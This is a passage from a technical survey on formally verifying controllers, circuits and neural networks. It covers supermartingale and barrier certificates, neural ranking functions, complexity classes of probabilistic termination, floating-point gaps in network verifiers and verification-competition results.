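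The same problem affects any system whose chance of failing in each hour never falls below some fixed positive level, whatever state it is in. The risk of ever failing can be low only if there are states from which disturbances can't cause a failure, or if the system tends to move further and further from danger.

The bound also depends on the assumed probabilities. Suppose the chance of an increase in the original example is actually 0.6. The risk is then at least $0.6^{13}$, or about 0.0013, which exceeds the bound of 0.001. The cube is no longer a supermartingale, because its average factor is 1.09. The square still is, with an average factor of 0.964, so the bound of 0.01 still holds. Here, a modelling error invalidates the certificate with the sharper bound first. None of these bounds holds against an opponent who can choose the factor, because the opponent could choose 1.2 thirteen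 times.

### Training a certificate and checking it

The powers of $x/10$ were easy to guess, but the movements of a robot under a neural controller are usually too complicated for this. Researchers therefore train a network to be the certificate, in a loop called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

1. Choose a finite set of sample states.
2. Train the network to reduce a penalty that is positive wherever a sample state violates one of the conditions.
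3. Use a checker to search the whole state space for a violation.
4. If the checker finds one, add that state to the samples and train again. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

If the loop tried the fourth power in the example, the checker could return $x = 1$, where the expected value rises from 0.0001 to about 0.000107. The loop may also run out of time without finding a certificate, which leaves the question open.

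Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, uses the term *neural proof* for a proof rule, which lists the conditions, combined with a trained network that meets them. He reports that pairing an imprecise learner with an exact verifier works on many kinds of problem, though he admits that the pairing seems odd.

Training doesn't have to be sound, because the final proof doesn't depend on it. Zhi and colleagues, for example, estimate the expected next value of the certificate $B$ from a few random successors of each sample state. They also simulate the system and add a penalty when the bound from the certificate is far from the simulated frequency. An error in either step can produce a bad candidate, but a sound checker will reject it. The checker divides the possible disturbances into small cells and uses an upper bound on $B$ for each, because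 an average over a few samples may be lower than the true expected value.

Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues used this division of labour while a simulated car was driving. They trained a network offline to propose a barrier certificate for whatever region the car might currently be in. A solver checks each proposal, and if the check fails, the car switches to a backup controller or stops. After 10 hours of training on a laptop, they obtained valid certificates in 99% of cases, compared with 78% when they ran the usual loop each time. The certificates cover the car only while it stays within a working region estimated from simulations.

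Some researchers replace the checker with statistics to save time. Abate describes a method that derives a guarantee from the training samples. This guarantee is weaker because the certificate is only probably valid. A statement such as "the risk is at most 0.01" needs a second number for the probability that the statement is wrong.

### Checking infinitely many states on a grid

A checker that evaluates the certificate at finitely many points can cover all the states between them if it has a bound on how fast the relevant functions can change. A *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is such a bound, since moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the function's output by at most $Ld$.

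Let $L_B$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the system's motion and the controller. If a state is within $\tau$ of a grid point, the value of $B$ there differs by at most $\tau L_B$, and the expected next value by at most $\tau L_B L_f (1 + L_\pi)$. Zhi and colleagues therefore require that at each grid point outside the unsafe set, the expected value of $B$ falls by at least

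$$\zeta = \tau\, L_B \bigl(1 + L_f(1 + L_\pi)\bigr).$$

This is enough to keep the expected value from rising at any state near a checked grid point. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the required fall but needs more points. With 100 points along each axis, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points and a four-dimensional one needs 100 million.

In the worked example, $x/10$ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, and one step stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.2. There is no controller, so the required fall is $0.22\tau$. With grid points 0.01 apart, every state is within $\tau = 0.005$ of a grid point, so $x/10$ must fall by at least 0.0011 on average. It falls by $0.015x$, which is enough at 0.08 and above but not at 0.07 and below. A finer grid moves this limit closer to 0 but never removes it, because $x/10$ doesn't fall at 0.

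This problem is general. Any certificate has a lowest value somewhere, and from there its expected value can't fall. At the nearest grid point, $B$ is at most $\tau L_B$ higher, so its expected value can't fall by $\zeta$ from there either. The condition as Zhi and colleagues print it therefore fails at that grid point, unless the point is unsafe. If it is unsafe, $B$ is close to 1 or higher everywhere, and the bound is useless. Zhi and colleagues do report useful bounds, so either their tool checks a slightly different condition or those bounds lack a valid certificate.

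One remedy is to require the expected value of $B$ to fall only until the system reaches a target region, so that $B$ can take its lowest value inside the target. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) uses such a condition for systems that move continuously under random disturbance. If $B$ is at most $\alpha$ at the start and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$. A separate argument must cover what happens after the system reaches the target.

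### Four controllers with noisy sensors

Zhi and colleagues tested their method on four neural controllers. One balances a pole on a moving cart, where the state is the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation speed of the pole. Another controls a pendulum, whose state is its angle and rotation speed. The other two, Tora and B1, are common test cases for verification tools. Zhi and colleagues added random errors of limited size to everything the controllers observed. They first looked for a certificate that no run would ever become unsafe and, if they found none, looked for a bound on the probability that a run would become unsafe.

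| System | Largest error for which they certified complete safety | Smallest error for which they did not | Unsafe simulated runs at that error | Average time to find a certificate that bounds the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.01 | 0.03 | 207 | 39 minutes |
| Pendulum | none | 0.01 | 675 | 32 minutes |
| Tora | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1,113 | 5 minutes |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 43 | 10 minutes |

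The pendulum controller received a certificate only when its observations were exact. Simulations produced unsafe runs in every case where the search for a certificate of complete safety failed, so a weakness in the method did not cause these failures.

The ordinary conditions were too strict for the cart with an error of 0.01 and Tora with 0.02. Zhi and colleagues succeeded with *2-inductive* certificates, which require that any two consecutive safe steps lead to another safe step. When used to bound a risk, these certificates were also about 25% faster to find, but the bounds were looser. If the expected value of $B$ never rises over two steps and rises by at most $c$ over one, the bound on the risk is $2B(s_0) + c$ instead of $B(s_0)$, because the even and odd steps each need their own bound.

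The risk bounds were consistent with the simulations. But Zhi and colleagues averaged them over 10,000 starting states, so some starting states could be dangerous even if the average was good. Simulations also run for a finite time, so they can't confirm a bound for unlimited time.

Zhi and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the probability of safety. As printed, its conditions are impossible to meet. They require $B$ to grow on average until the run becomes unsafe, never to exceed 1, and to be lower in unsafe states than in starting states. But if $B$ keeps growing on average, its average can't end up below its starting value. The requirement about unsafe states is probably a misprint, because the result follows without it.

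### Value functions as certificates

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many such programs learn a *value function* $V$, which estimates the total future reward from each state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a suitable reward, the value function already contains a certificate.

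Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 at every step that it spends in a target region, and that once there it never leaves. The largest possible value is $C = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and the certificate is

$$W(s) = C - V(s).$$

As the system approaches the target, less time remains until the reward, so $V$ rises on average and $W$ falls. $W$ is 0 at the target.

One of their examples is a state that starts at 100. Each step halves it and adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. It falls below 1 on the seventh step and then stays between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, $W$ starts at about 6.8 and falls by about 0.94 in the first step.

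This method certifies properties that hold with probability 1, and it covers more than reaching a target. Abate, Contro and colleagues prove their theorems for any property expressible as a combination of requirements of the form "if $A$ happens infinitely often, then so does $B$". They also give a second reward design that doesn't require knowing in advance which regions the system will never leave.

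They tested both designs on a 20 by 20 grid with walls and holes, where an agent moved in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that always succeeded with one that sometimes failed. The certificates were valid for all eight policies that always succeeded and invalid for the other eight. According to an independent program, those other policies had probabilities of success ranging from 0.02 to 0.83.

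This test used exact value functions, found by solving linear equations, which is possible for a few hundred states. A learned value function is only an approximation, so it would still have to pass a check. The margin for error can be very small. If the target is 1,000 steps away on average and the discount factor is 0.99, the theorem guarantees an expected fall of only about 0.0000004, on a scale that goes up to 100. The theorems also assume a known set of states that the system never leaves. On the grid, listing the reachable states gives this set, but a continuous system requires an invariant, which the value function doesn't supply.

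### Solvers with a tolerance

Checking a neural certificate often involves sines, exponentials and other functions for which nobody knows an exact decision procedure. Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues use the solver Z3 for polynomials and dReal for more general functions. dReal works with a small positive tolerance $\delta$ that the user chooses.

*Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) sets out what such a solver guarantees when every variable has a limited range. Given a set of conditions, the solver always stops with one of two answers:

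- "Unsatisfiable" means that no values meet the conditions.
- "Delta-satisfiable" means that some values meet the conditions after one loosens each of them by $\delta$.

If the conditions describe a violation of the certificate, an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that the certificate is valid, while "delta-satisfiable" may be a false alarm. The loop is therefore sound, but it may reject valid certificates. According to *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), a numerical method is suitable for formal verification, despite its inexact calculations, if its answers provably always have these meanings. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) reports that dReal also produces proofs of its answers, which a proof assistant can check.

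The certificate $x/10$ can cause a false alarm. A violation would be a state where the certificate's expected value rises, but the expected change is $-0.015x$, which is never above 0. At $x = 0$ the change is exactly 0, so loosening the condition by any $\delta$ makes this state count as a violation. The solver may therefore return "delta-satisfiable" however small $\delta$ is. If a certificate meets all its conditions with a margin, a small enough $\delta$ rules out such false alarms.

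### When a certificate must exist

*Converse theorems* state conditions under which every safe system has a certificate. For systems without noise, the usual condition is *robust safety*, meaning the system remains safe if its equations change slightly.

*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that every robustly safe system governed by an ordinary differential equation has a barrier certificate. The proof builds the certificate from states that the system can reach within a finite time, rather than from the set of all reachable states, which may take unlimited time to work out. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) obtains certificates for robustly safe systems from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022)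 extends the result to systems whose equations permit several motions from the same state and to unbounded safe regions.

Some systems are safe but not robustly safe. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) gives the example of a state $x$ that changes at the rate $x$ and must never become negative. If it starts at 0, it stays there, and if it starts above 0, it grows. But any constant downward push, however small, would take it from 0 into the unsafe region. If every state from 0 upwards is a possible start, the strict conditions for continuous motion have no solution. $B$ would have to equal 0 at $x = 0$ and be falling there, but the state doesn't move at 0, so $B$ can't change.

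The car from the earlier proof has a similar problem. Under full braking, the quantity its safety depends on stays constant instead of improving, and with slightly weaker brakes, some of the permitted starting states would lead to a crash. The proof in differential dynamic logic succeeded because the logic's rules don't require strict improvement. Engineers lose little by requiring robust safety, since real brakes and sensors never match their equations exactly.

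For systems with noise, a perfect certificate for the risk always exists. Let $h(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states and never negative, and from any other state its expected next value equals its current value. So $h$ meets all three conditions, and its bound is the exact risk. But, like the set of reachable states, $h$ may have no usable formula.

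Abate describes the question of when certificates must exist as newer and less explored than the question of which certificates are sound. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) answers the newer question for systems whose states can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for the same wide class of properties as the work on value functions. A certificate exists whenever such a property holds with probability 1. If the probability is lower, there are certificates that prove bounds arbitrarily close to it.

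Their example is a casino that gives each gambler \$1 and lets them play for ever, winning or losing \$1 in each round. The coin is fair while the gambler is out of debt and favours the casino while the gambler is in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt for ever, because a gambler who is out of debt falls into debt with probability 1, and each time they do, they have at least a fixed positive chance of never getting out.

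A certificate that falls on average by a fixed amount in each solvent round can't prove this. If the certificate starts at $B(s_0)$, never becomes negative and falls on average by $\varepsilon$ in each of these rounds, the expected number of rounds is at most $B(s_0)/\varepsilon$. But the expected number of rounds before a gambler with a fair coin goes into debt is infinite, because a few extremely long winning periods dominate the average. Abate and Ichtchenko solve the problem by dividing the claim into parts about reaching certain regions and parts about staying in them, each with its own certificate.

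### Probability and the arithmetical hierarchy

As with invariants, a suitable function may exist even though no checker can confirm it. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, classify how hard claims about programs that toss coins are to establish. For a given program and input, their results lead to these classifications:

| Claim | What it says when written out | Level |
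|---|---|---|
| The risk is greater than $p$ | There is an $n$ for which the risk within $n$ steps exceeds $p$ | Sigma-1 |
| The risk is at most $p$ | For every $n$, the risk within $n$ steps is at most $p$ | Pi-1 |
| The program stops with probability 1 | For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $n$ for which it stops within $n$ steps with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ | Pi-2 |
| The expected running time is finite | There is a $c$ such that for every $n$, the expected time spent in the first $n$ steps is at most $c$ | Sigma-2 |

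A bound on the risk for all time is thus at the same level as an ordinary safety claim. If it is false, one can eventually find enough unsafe runs to refute it.

Whether an ordinary program stops on a given input is a Sigma-1 question. Whether a program with coin tosses stops with probability 1 on a given input, called *almost-sure termination*, is harder: it is Pi-2-complete. *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) proves this with a short construction. For any ordinary program $Q$, a new program tosses a coin until it lands heads, counts the tosses, and runs $Q$ on the input with that number. Every input has a positive chance of being chosen, so the new program stops with probability 1 exactly when $Q$ stops on every input. Deciding almost-sure termination on one input can therefore be as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program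 stops on all inputs.

A program with a finite expected running time stops with probability 1, but finite expected running time isn't easier to establish. Kaminski and Katoen prove that deciding whether the expected running time is finite is Sigma-2-complete for a single input and Pi-3-complete for all inputs. The Pi-3 form has one more quantifier alternation than the response rule.

The claim that a program has a checkable certificate is only Sigma-1, so every sound checker misses some programs that stop with probability 1. By Abate and Ichtchenko's theorem, each of these programs still has a valid supermartingale certificate as a mathematical function, but no finite description of that function comes with a proof that the checker accepts.

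## Circuits that must always eventually respond

Most of the properties proved so far would also hold for a system that does nothing useful, such as a car that always brakes. Hardware engineers also have to show that a circuit keeps working, for example that a transmitter always returns to the state in which it can take new data. This is a response property, and proving it requires a measure of progress as well as an invariant.

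Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, use neural networks to prove such claims. The network is again the proof's certificate, but the system being verified is an ordinary digital circuit with no neural network in it. The network assigns a number to each state of the circuit and can be discarded once a solver has checked it.

### Measures that cannot fall for ever

A *ranking function* gives each state a value that falls at every step until the awaited event. If the value is a whole number that starts at 12 and cannot go below 0, the event happens within 12 steps.

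Floyd proved a more general rule in 1967, in which the values can come from any *well-founded* order, meaning one in which no sequence falls for ever. Gasarch (2011) explains in *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices* that an endless run would produce an endless falling sequence of values, which a well-founded order doesn't allow. The positive real numbers are not well-founded under their usual order, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on falls for ever.

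The general rule matters when nobody can bound the waiting time in advance. Suppose a request waits in a queue. Let $a$ be the number of jobs that must still start before the system answers, and $b$ the number of steps left in the current job. Each step lowers $b$ by 1 until it reaches 0. The next step then lowers $a$ by 1 and resets $b$ to the length of the next job, which comes from outside the system and can be any whole number. The system answers when both are 0.

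Neither number is a ranking function by itself, since $a$ usually stays the same and $b$ sometimes increases. But we can order the pairs $(a, b)$ like words in a dictionary, comparing $a$ first and $b$ only if the values of $a$ are equal. Then (1, 1000000) is below (2, 0), and every step lowers the pair. This order is well-founded. In any falling sequence, $a$ can fall only finitely many times, and after its last fall $b$ must fall at every step. Since $b$ can also fall only finitely many times in a row, the sequence must end, so the system always answers.

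From (2, 3), the answer comes after $5 + n_1 + n_2$ steps, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two jobs still to start. That is 19 steps for jobs of length 4 and 10, and 2,000,005 steps for two jobs of length one million. Because the jobs can be arbitrarily long, there is no bound at the start on the number of steps.

For the same reason, no ranking function with whole-number values exists here. Suppose (1, 0) had the value $m$. The next state could be $(0, m)$, whose value would have to be below $m$. But that state is $m$ steps from the end, so its value is at least $m$.

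The claim is that for every starting pair and every list of job lengths, there is a step at which the system answers. One number can encode the pair and the list, so the claim has the Pi-2 form. If a bound on that step were known at the start, the claim would set a deadline, which would make it a safety claim.

A ranking function reduces the work to proving a Pi-1 statement, that every possible step from every state lowers the function's value. Because the order is well-founded, the value cannot fall forever, so a response must eventually come. Pérez-Acle proved that response is Pi-2-complete, so no sound checker can confirm a ranking function for every program that always responds.

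### From a requirement to a falling number

Engineers often write requirements for circuits in *linear temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A typical requirement from the tests that Giacobbe and colleagues ran in 2024 is that if the reset signal eventually stays off, the "ready" signal comes on again and again. The condition about the reset signal is a *fairness assumption*, which excludes runs where the surroundings obstruct the system for ever. Without it, the circuit could not meet the requirement, because someone could keep resetting it before it got ready. Nine of the ten designs they tested have such an assumption.

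The method has four steps:

1. A program translates the opposite of the requirement into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite machine that reads a run of the circuit and has certain marked states. The automaton can visit marked states infinitely often exactly when the run violates the requirement.
2. A simulator runs the circuit and the automaton together from random states, with random inputs, and records each step.
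3. Training adjusts a network until its value falls at every recorded step that leaves a marked state and does not rise at any other recorded step.
4. A solver searches all possible steps for one that breaks these conditions.

If no such step exists, every run visits marked states only finitely often, so no run violates the requirement. If the solver finds one, the procedure adds it to the samples and resumes training, as in the loop for barrier certificates.

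One example is a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties, and repeats this for ever. It must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. At any time, the automaton can switch from its initial state to a marked state that stands for "never full from now on", where it can continue only while the buffer isn't full. A similar marked state stands for "never empty from now on".

In the "never full" state, the network's value is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. It is 8 when the buffer is empty, 7 when it holds one packet, and so on down to 1 when it is full. The value would jump to 14 at the next step, but this doesn't invalidate the proof, because the automaton has no transition from this state once the buffer is full. In the initial state the value is always 14, so it never rises when the automaton switches to the "never full" state.

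The same construction handles resets. Here the marked state means "no reset and no ready signal from now on", so another reset rules it out. The value only has to fall during stretches without a reset, so the proof allows any number of resets and needs no bound on when the last one comes.

The networks are tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units and separate parameters for each state of the automaton. Giacobbe and colleagues convert all parameters to integers before the solver checks the network, so rounding after training can't invalidate the proof. The conversion also makes the order well-founded, because a circuit with finitely many states can produce only finitely many integer values.

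The result still depends on the programs that build the automaton, translate the circuit into logic and search for a bad step. A bug in any of them could make a false claim appear proved, as with the unchecked axiom in the dosing proof.

### Results on 194 tasks

Giacobbe and colleagues made 194 tasks from ten common hardware designs by varying their sizes, and gave each tool five hours per task. They compared their method with two leading academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, and two commercial tools that they did not name. The table also shows the two designs on which the neural method did worst, a display controller (VGA) and a serial transmitter (UART):

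| Tool | All tasks (194) | VGA (10) | UART (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural method | 180 | 0 | 10 |
| Commercial tool X | 156 | 10 | 10 |
| nuXmv | 117 | 3 | 10 |
| ABC | 57 | 3 | 10 |
| Commercial tool Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neural method was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the tasks and faster than tool X on 75%. It needed less than eight minutes per task to complete as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours.

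On the display controller, training got stuck before the penalty reached zero. This is not evidence against the circuit, since tool X proved all ten claims. A variant with a single network for all states of the automaton also proved nine of them, though it failed on 61% of the tasks overall. On the transmitter, the existing tools needed at most a few seconds, while the neural method took between half a minute and half an hour.

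Giacobbe and colleagues based the method on the observation that checking a certificate is much simpler than solving the whole problem. But checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks. Training usually finished within five minutes, and the solver found a counterexample to the trained network in only four tasks. The designs are textbook patterns, and Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other hardware.

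### Adding an invariant

The 2024 method requires the value to behave correctly in every state, including states the circuit never reaches. Some correct circuits fail this test, much as the water tank failed at level 12.

For example, a counter might start at 0, go up to 63 and then wrap around. Signal $a$ is on while the count is below 60, and signal $b$ is on when it is exactly 60. The circuit must keep $a$ on until $b$ comes on. It does this when it starts at 0, but it would fail if it started at 61, where both signals are off, so no ranking function can cover such a start.

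*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by adding a threshold $\kappa$. The network's value must be at most $\kappa$ in every starting state, and the conditions on steps apply only to states where it is at most $\kappa$. A step from such a state never raises the value, so it cannot lead above the threshold. The states at or below $\kappa$ therefore form an inductive invariant, and one network proves both safety and response. For the counter, the value is 61 at the start and falls to 1 at a count of 60, and the bad states lie above the threshold.

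They also replaced gradual training with a constraint solver, which calculates parameters that satisfy all the samples exactly. They tested the new method on 634 tasks from eleven designs. In the table, "liveness" covers response and similar claims:

| Type of claim | Tasks | New method | 2024 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | not applicable | 206 | 196 | 206 |
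| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 172 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | not applicable | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The new method proved none of the 16 liveness claims about a load-store unit, while the 2024 method proved 15. Across all tasks, the constraint solver Gurobi returned no usable result in 13% of cases. Only two of these were timeouts, and the rest came from memory crashes, numerical mismatches or settings that allowed no solution. The solver Z3 raised the overall success rate from 87% to 96% but was about seven times slower.

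The 2024 method also gave different results when they ran it again. On the original ten designs, it completed 172 tasks instead of 180. It completed 9 of 10 tasks on the display controller, up from 0, but only 3 of 14 on an LCD controller, down from 14. Whether the method finds a certificate evidently depends on details of the set-up, but any certificate that passes the check is equally good.

### Finite circuits and complete rules

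A circuit has finitely many states, so an algorithm can decide whether it meets a requirement written in temporal logic. This problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

Without a fairness assumption, a circuit that always eventually responds must do so within a number of steps no greater than its number of states. As with programs that have finite memory, a longer wait would repeat a state, and repeating the same inputs could then keep the request unanswered for ever. Guaranteeing an eventual response is therefore equivalent to guaranteeing one by some deadline, though that deadline may be astronomically long.

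The 2025 form of certificate is complete for finite circuits, meaning that every finite circuit that meets its requirement has such a certificate. We can take the reachable states of the circuit and automaton together as the invariant. Each state's value is the largest number of visits to marked states that can still follow, including the current state if it is marked. A large enough network could store these values as a table, but Giacobbe and colleagues consider this impractical for all but toy examples. Their procedure is incomplete because training may fail.

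For programs with unlimited memory, Floyd's rule is complete in a weaker sense. Gasarch notes that every program that always terminates has a ranking function into some well-founded order, but which orders are needed depends on how the program's environment can influence it.

If each step offers only finitely many choices and there is no fairness assumption, whole numbers are enough, because there is a longest possible run from any state. Otherwise, some choice at each step would leave arbitrarily long runs possible, and following those choices would produce an endless run. Response stays at the Pi-2 level for such programs.

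If numbers from outside can be of any size, the proof may need *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers beyond infinity. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$, is larger than every whole number, and the pair $(a, b)$ in the queue corresponds to $\omega \cdot a + b$. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, credit Chandra, and Apt and Plotkin, with showing that a complete rule needs all ordinals below the *Church–Kleene ordinal*, the first one too large for any program to describe.

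Fairness has the same effect even if each step offers only two choices. Suppose a program can either add 1 to $b$ or move on at each step, and we assume only that it eventually moves on. Then $b$ can end up as any whole number, just as if it had come from outside.

Whether a program always ends under these conditions is a question above the whole arithmetical hierarchy. The claim is that "for every infinite sequence of inputs, the program ends at some step". No single number can encode an infinite sequence, so this "for every" is stronger than the one in Pi-2. Logicians call the level *Pi-1-1*, which is not the same as Pi-1. Gasarch cites Kleene's proof that the problem is complete for this level and that every problem in the arithmetical hierarchy translates into it. Cook's relative completeness therefore cannot be achieved here, because even an oracle for all true statements of arithmetic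 would not be enough. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that deciding whether the expected running time is finite is equally hard for programs that combine coin tosses with outside choices.

Proofs of response also require more trust in the underlying theory than proofs of "never" claims do. A "never" claim only needs the theory to be consistent, but a consistent theory can prove that a program stops when it runs for ever. For example, let a program search for a contradiction in *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If these axioms are consistent, the program never stops. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem then implies that we can add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction, and the enlarged theory proves that the program stops.

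A proof that every request gets an answer can be trusted if every Sigma-1 statement that its theory proves is true. The theory also proves, for each particular $n$, the Sigma-1 statement "there is a step at which request $n$ gets its answer", so each of these statements is true.

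## Verified networks that run on inexact arithmetic

A theorem about a neural network can be correct and still be false of the network that runs, because most network proofs treat numbers as exact and computers round them. In *double precision*, a standard number format, a computer keeps about 16 significant digits. Near $10^{16}$ the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so it rounds $10^{16}+1$ to $10^{16}$. As a result,

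$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0, \qquad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1.$$

The order of summation therefore changes the result, and so does the number format. For example, $(2^{24}+1) - 2^{24}$ is 1 in double precision but 0 in *single precision*, which keeps about 7 digits.

Every unit in a network adds up many products, and the software orders the additions to suit the hardware. When many processor cores share the work, that order can change from one run to the next. Because the arithmetic is inexact, the same trained network amounts to many slightly different programs, depending on where and how it runs.

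### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and *practically sound* if its bounds also contain every output the deployed network might compute.

Many verifiers calculate with intervals and round outward (lower bounds down, upper bounds up). This makes them theoretically sound, but their intervals can still miss the network's actual output. If such a verifier evaluates $10^{16} - 10^{16} + 1$ from left to right, no step needs rounding, so the interval contains only 1, but a network that adds the terms in a different order can get 0. Exact arithmetic gives the same interval, so it doesn't help. Szász and colleagues prove that this gap exists for all the standard ways of calculating sound bounds, unless the verifier follows the order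 the network uses.

One test of real verifiers used altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The altered versions are 98.11% accurate in some computing environments and 0.11% accurate in others. Two versions react to the number format and three to the order of summation. The tests for summation order used eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. Eight verifiers checked, for 100 images, whether small changes to the image could alter the network's answer. A practically sound verifier would certify none of the images.

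| What triggers the wrong answers | Environments that triggered them | Verifiers that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | All with the chosen format | All eight |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | None |
| Order, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order, hardest to detect | None of 8 | All eight |

The other four verifiers, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono, caught the harder case, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck. In one setting, processing ten images at a time instead of one changed a network's wrong answers to right ones.

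These networks were deliberately built to fool verifiers, so the results matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. The hardest case is also the least realistic, since no tested environment triggered it. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure because it is hard to list every order in which a complex environment might carry out the arithmetic operations.

### Rounding errors in ordinary networks

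*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already shown that rounding can make a verifier's result wrong even if nobody has tampered with the network. Jia and Rinard trained networks to recognise digits and small photographs. For certain images, MIPVerify had certified that no change within a fixed limit would alter the network's answer, but they found changed images within that limit that the running network put in a different class. They found such images for each of five ways PyTorch can carry out the same calculation, searching separately for each because the rounding errors differed. They also got a false result from a second verifier, CROWN, using a network they designed themselves.

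Rounding shifts a network's scores only slightly, so these failures occur where the verifier's claim is barely true. Jia and Rinard prove that if a network's output changes continuously with its input, and the network robustly assigns some but not all inputs to a class, then some inputs are robust by an arbitrarily small margin. An attacker who can choose the inputs can look for one of these.

### How hard it is to cover every order

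Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness. To cover every order of addition with intervals, a verifier would have to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. They prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest result. A similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is known to be NP-hard (at least as hard as every NP-complete problem) when the numbers have mixed signs. Szász and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that their problem is also NP-hard.

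Even if they are right, this shows only that the *exact* range of results is hard to find. A sound verifier can use a wider range, and numerical analysis supplies one. Suppose a computer adds $n$ numbers and rounds each intermediate result to the nearest number it can store. If no result is too large to store, then for every order

$$|\text{computed sum} - \text{exact sum}| \le (n-1)\,u\,\bigl(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|\bigr),$$

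where $u$ is $2^{-53}$ in double precision and $2^{-24}$ in single precision. In the example with $10^{16}$, the right side is about 4.4, so the range around the exact sum covers both 0 and 1.

A verifier could add such an allowance at every unit with little extra work, though it would also have to allow for rounding in the products and carry the errors through later layers. It would lose completeness, because wider ranges leave more true claims unproved. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the allowance is about $10^{-11}$ in double precision but 0.006 in single precision. Some fast methods for image networks do more than reorder the calculation, and Jia and Rinard leave open how well conservative bounds would work for them.

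### Wrong answers in verification competitions

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests for these with SAT ReLU, a benchmark that turns logic puzzles with known answers into 100 claims about networks, half of them true. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV each left between 41 and 82 claims undecided but made no mistakes. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. Its designer acknowledges that its "no violation" verdicts are unsound, since they rely on sampling.

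For most other claims in the competition, nobody knows the answer in advance. If tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that causes it. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless some tool finds such an input. The table shows the wrong answers recorded in the main track in 2025 and in 2026, the latter from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

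| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of $10^{-6}$ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

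These numbers include both false proofs and reported violations that lacked a valid input. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted the inputs Agate supplied. For example, Agate received exactly 17 penalties on a benchmark with 17 violated claims. Reporting a violation with an invalid input loses points, but it doesn't make an unsafe network look safe.

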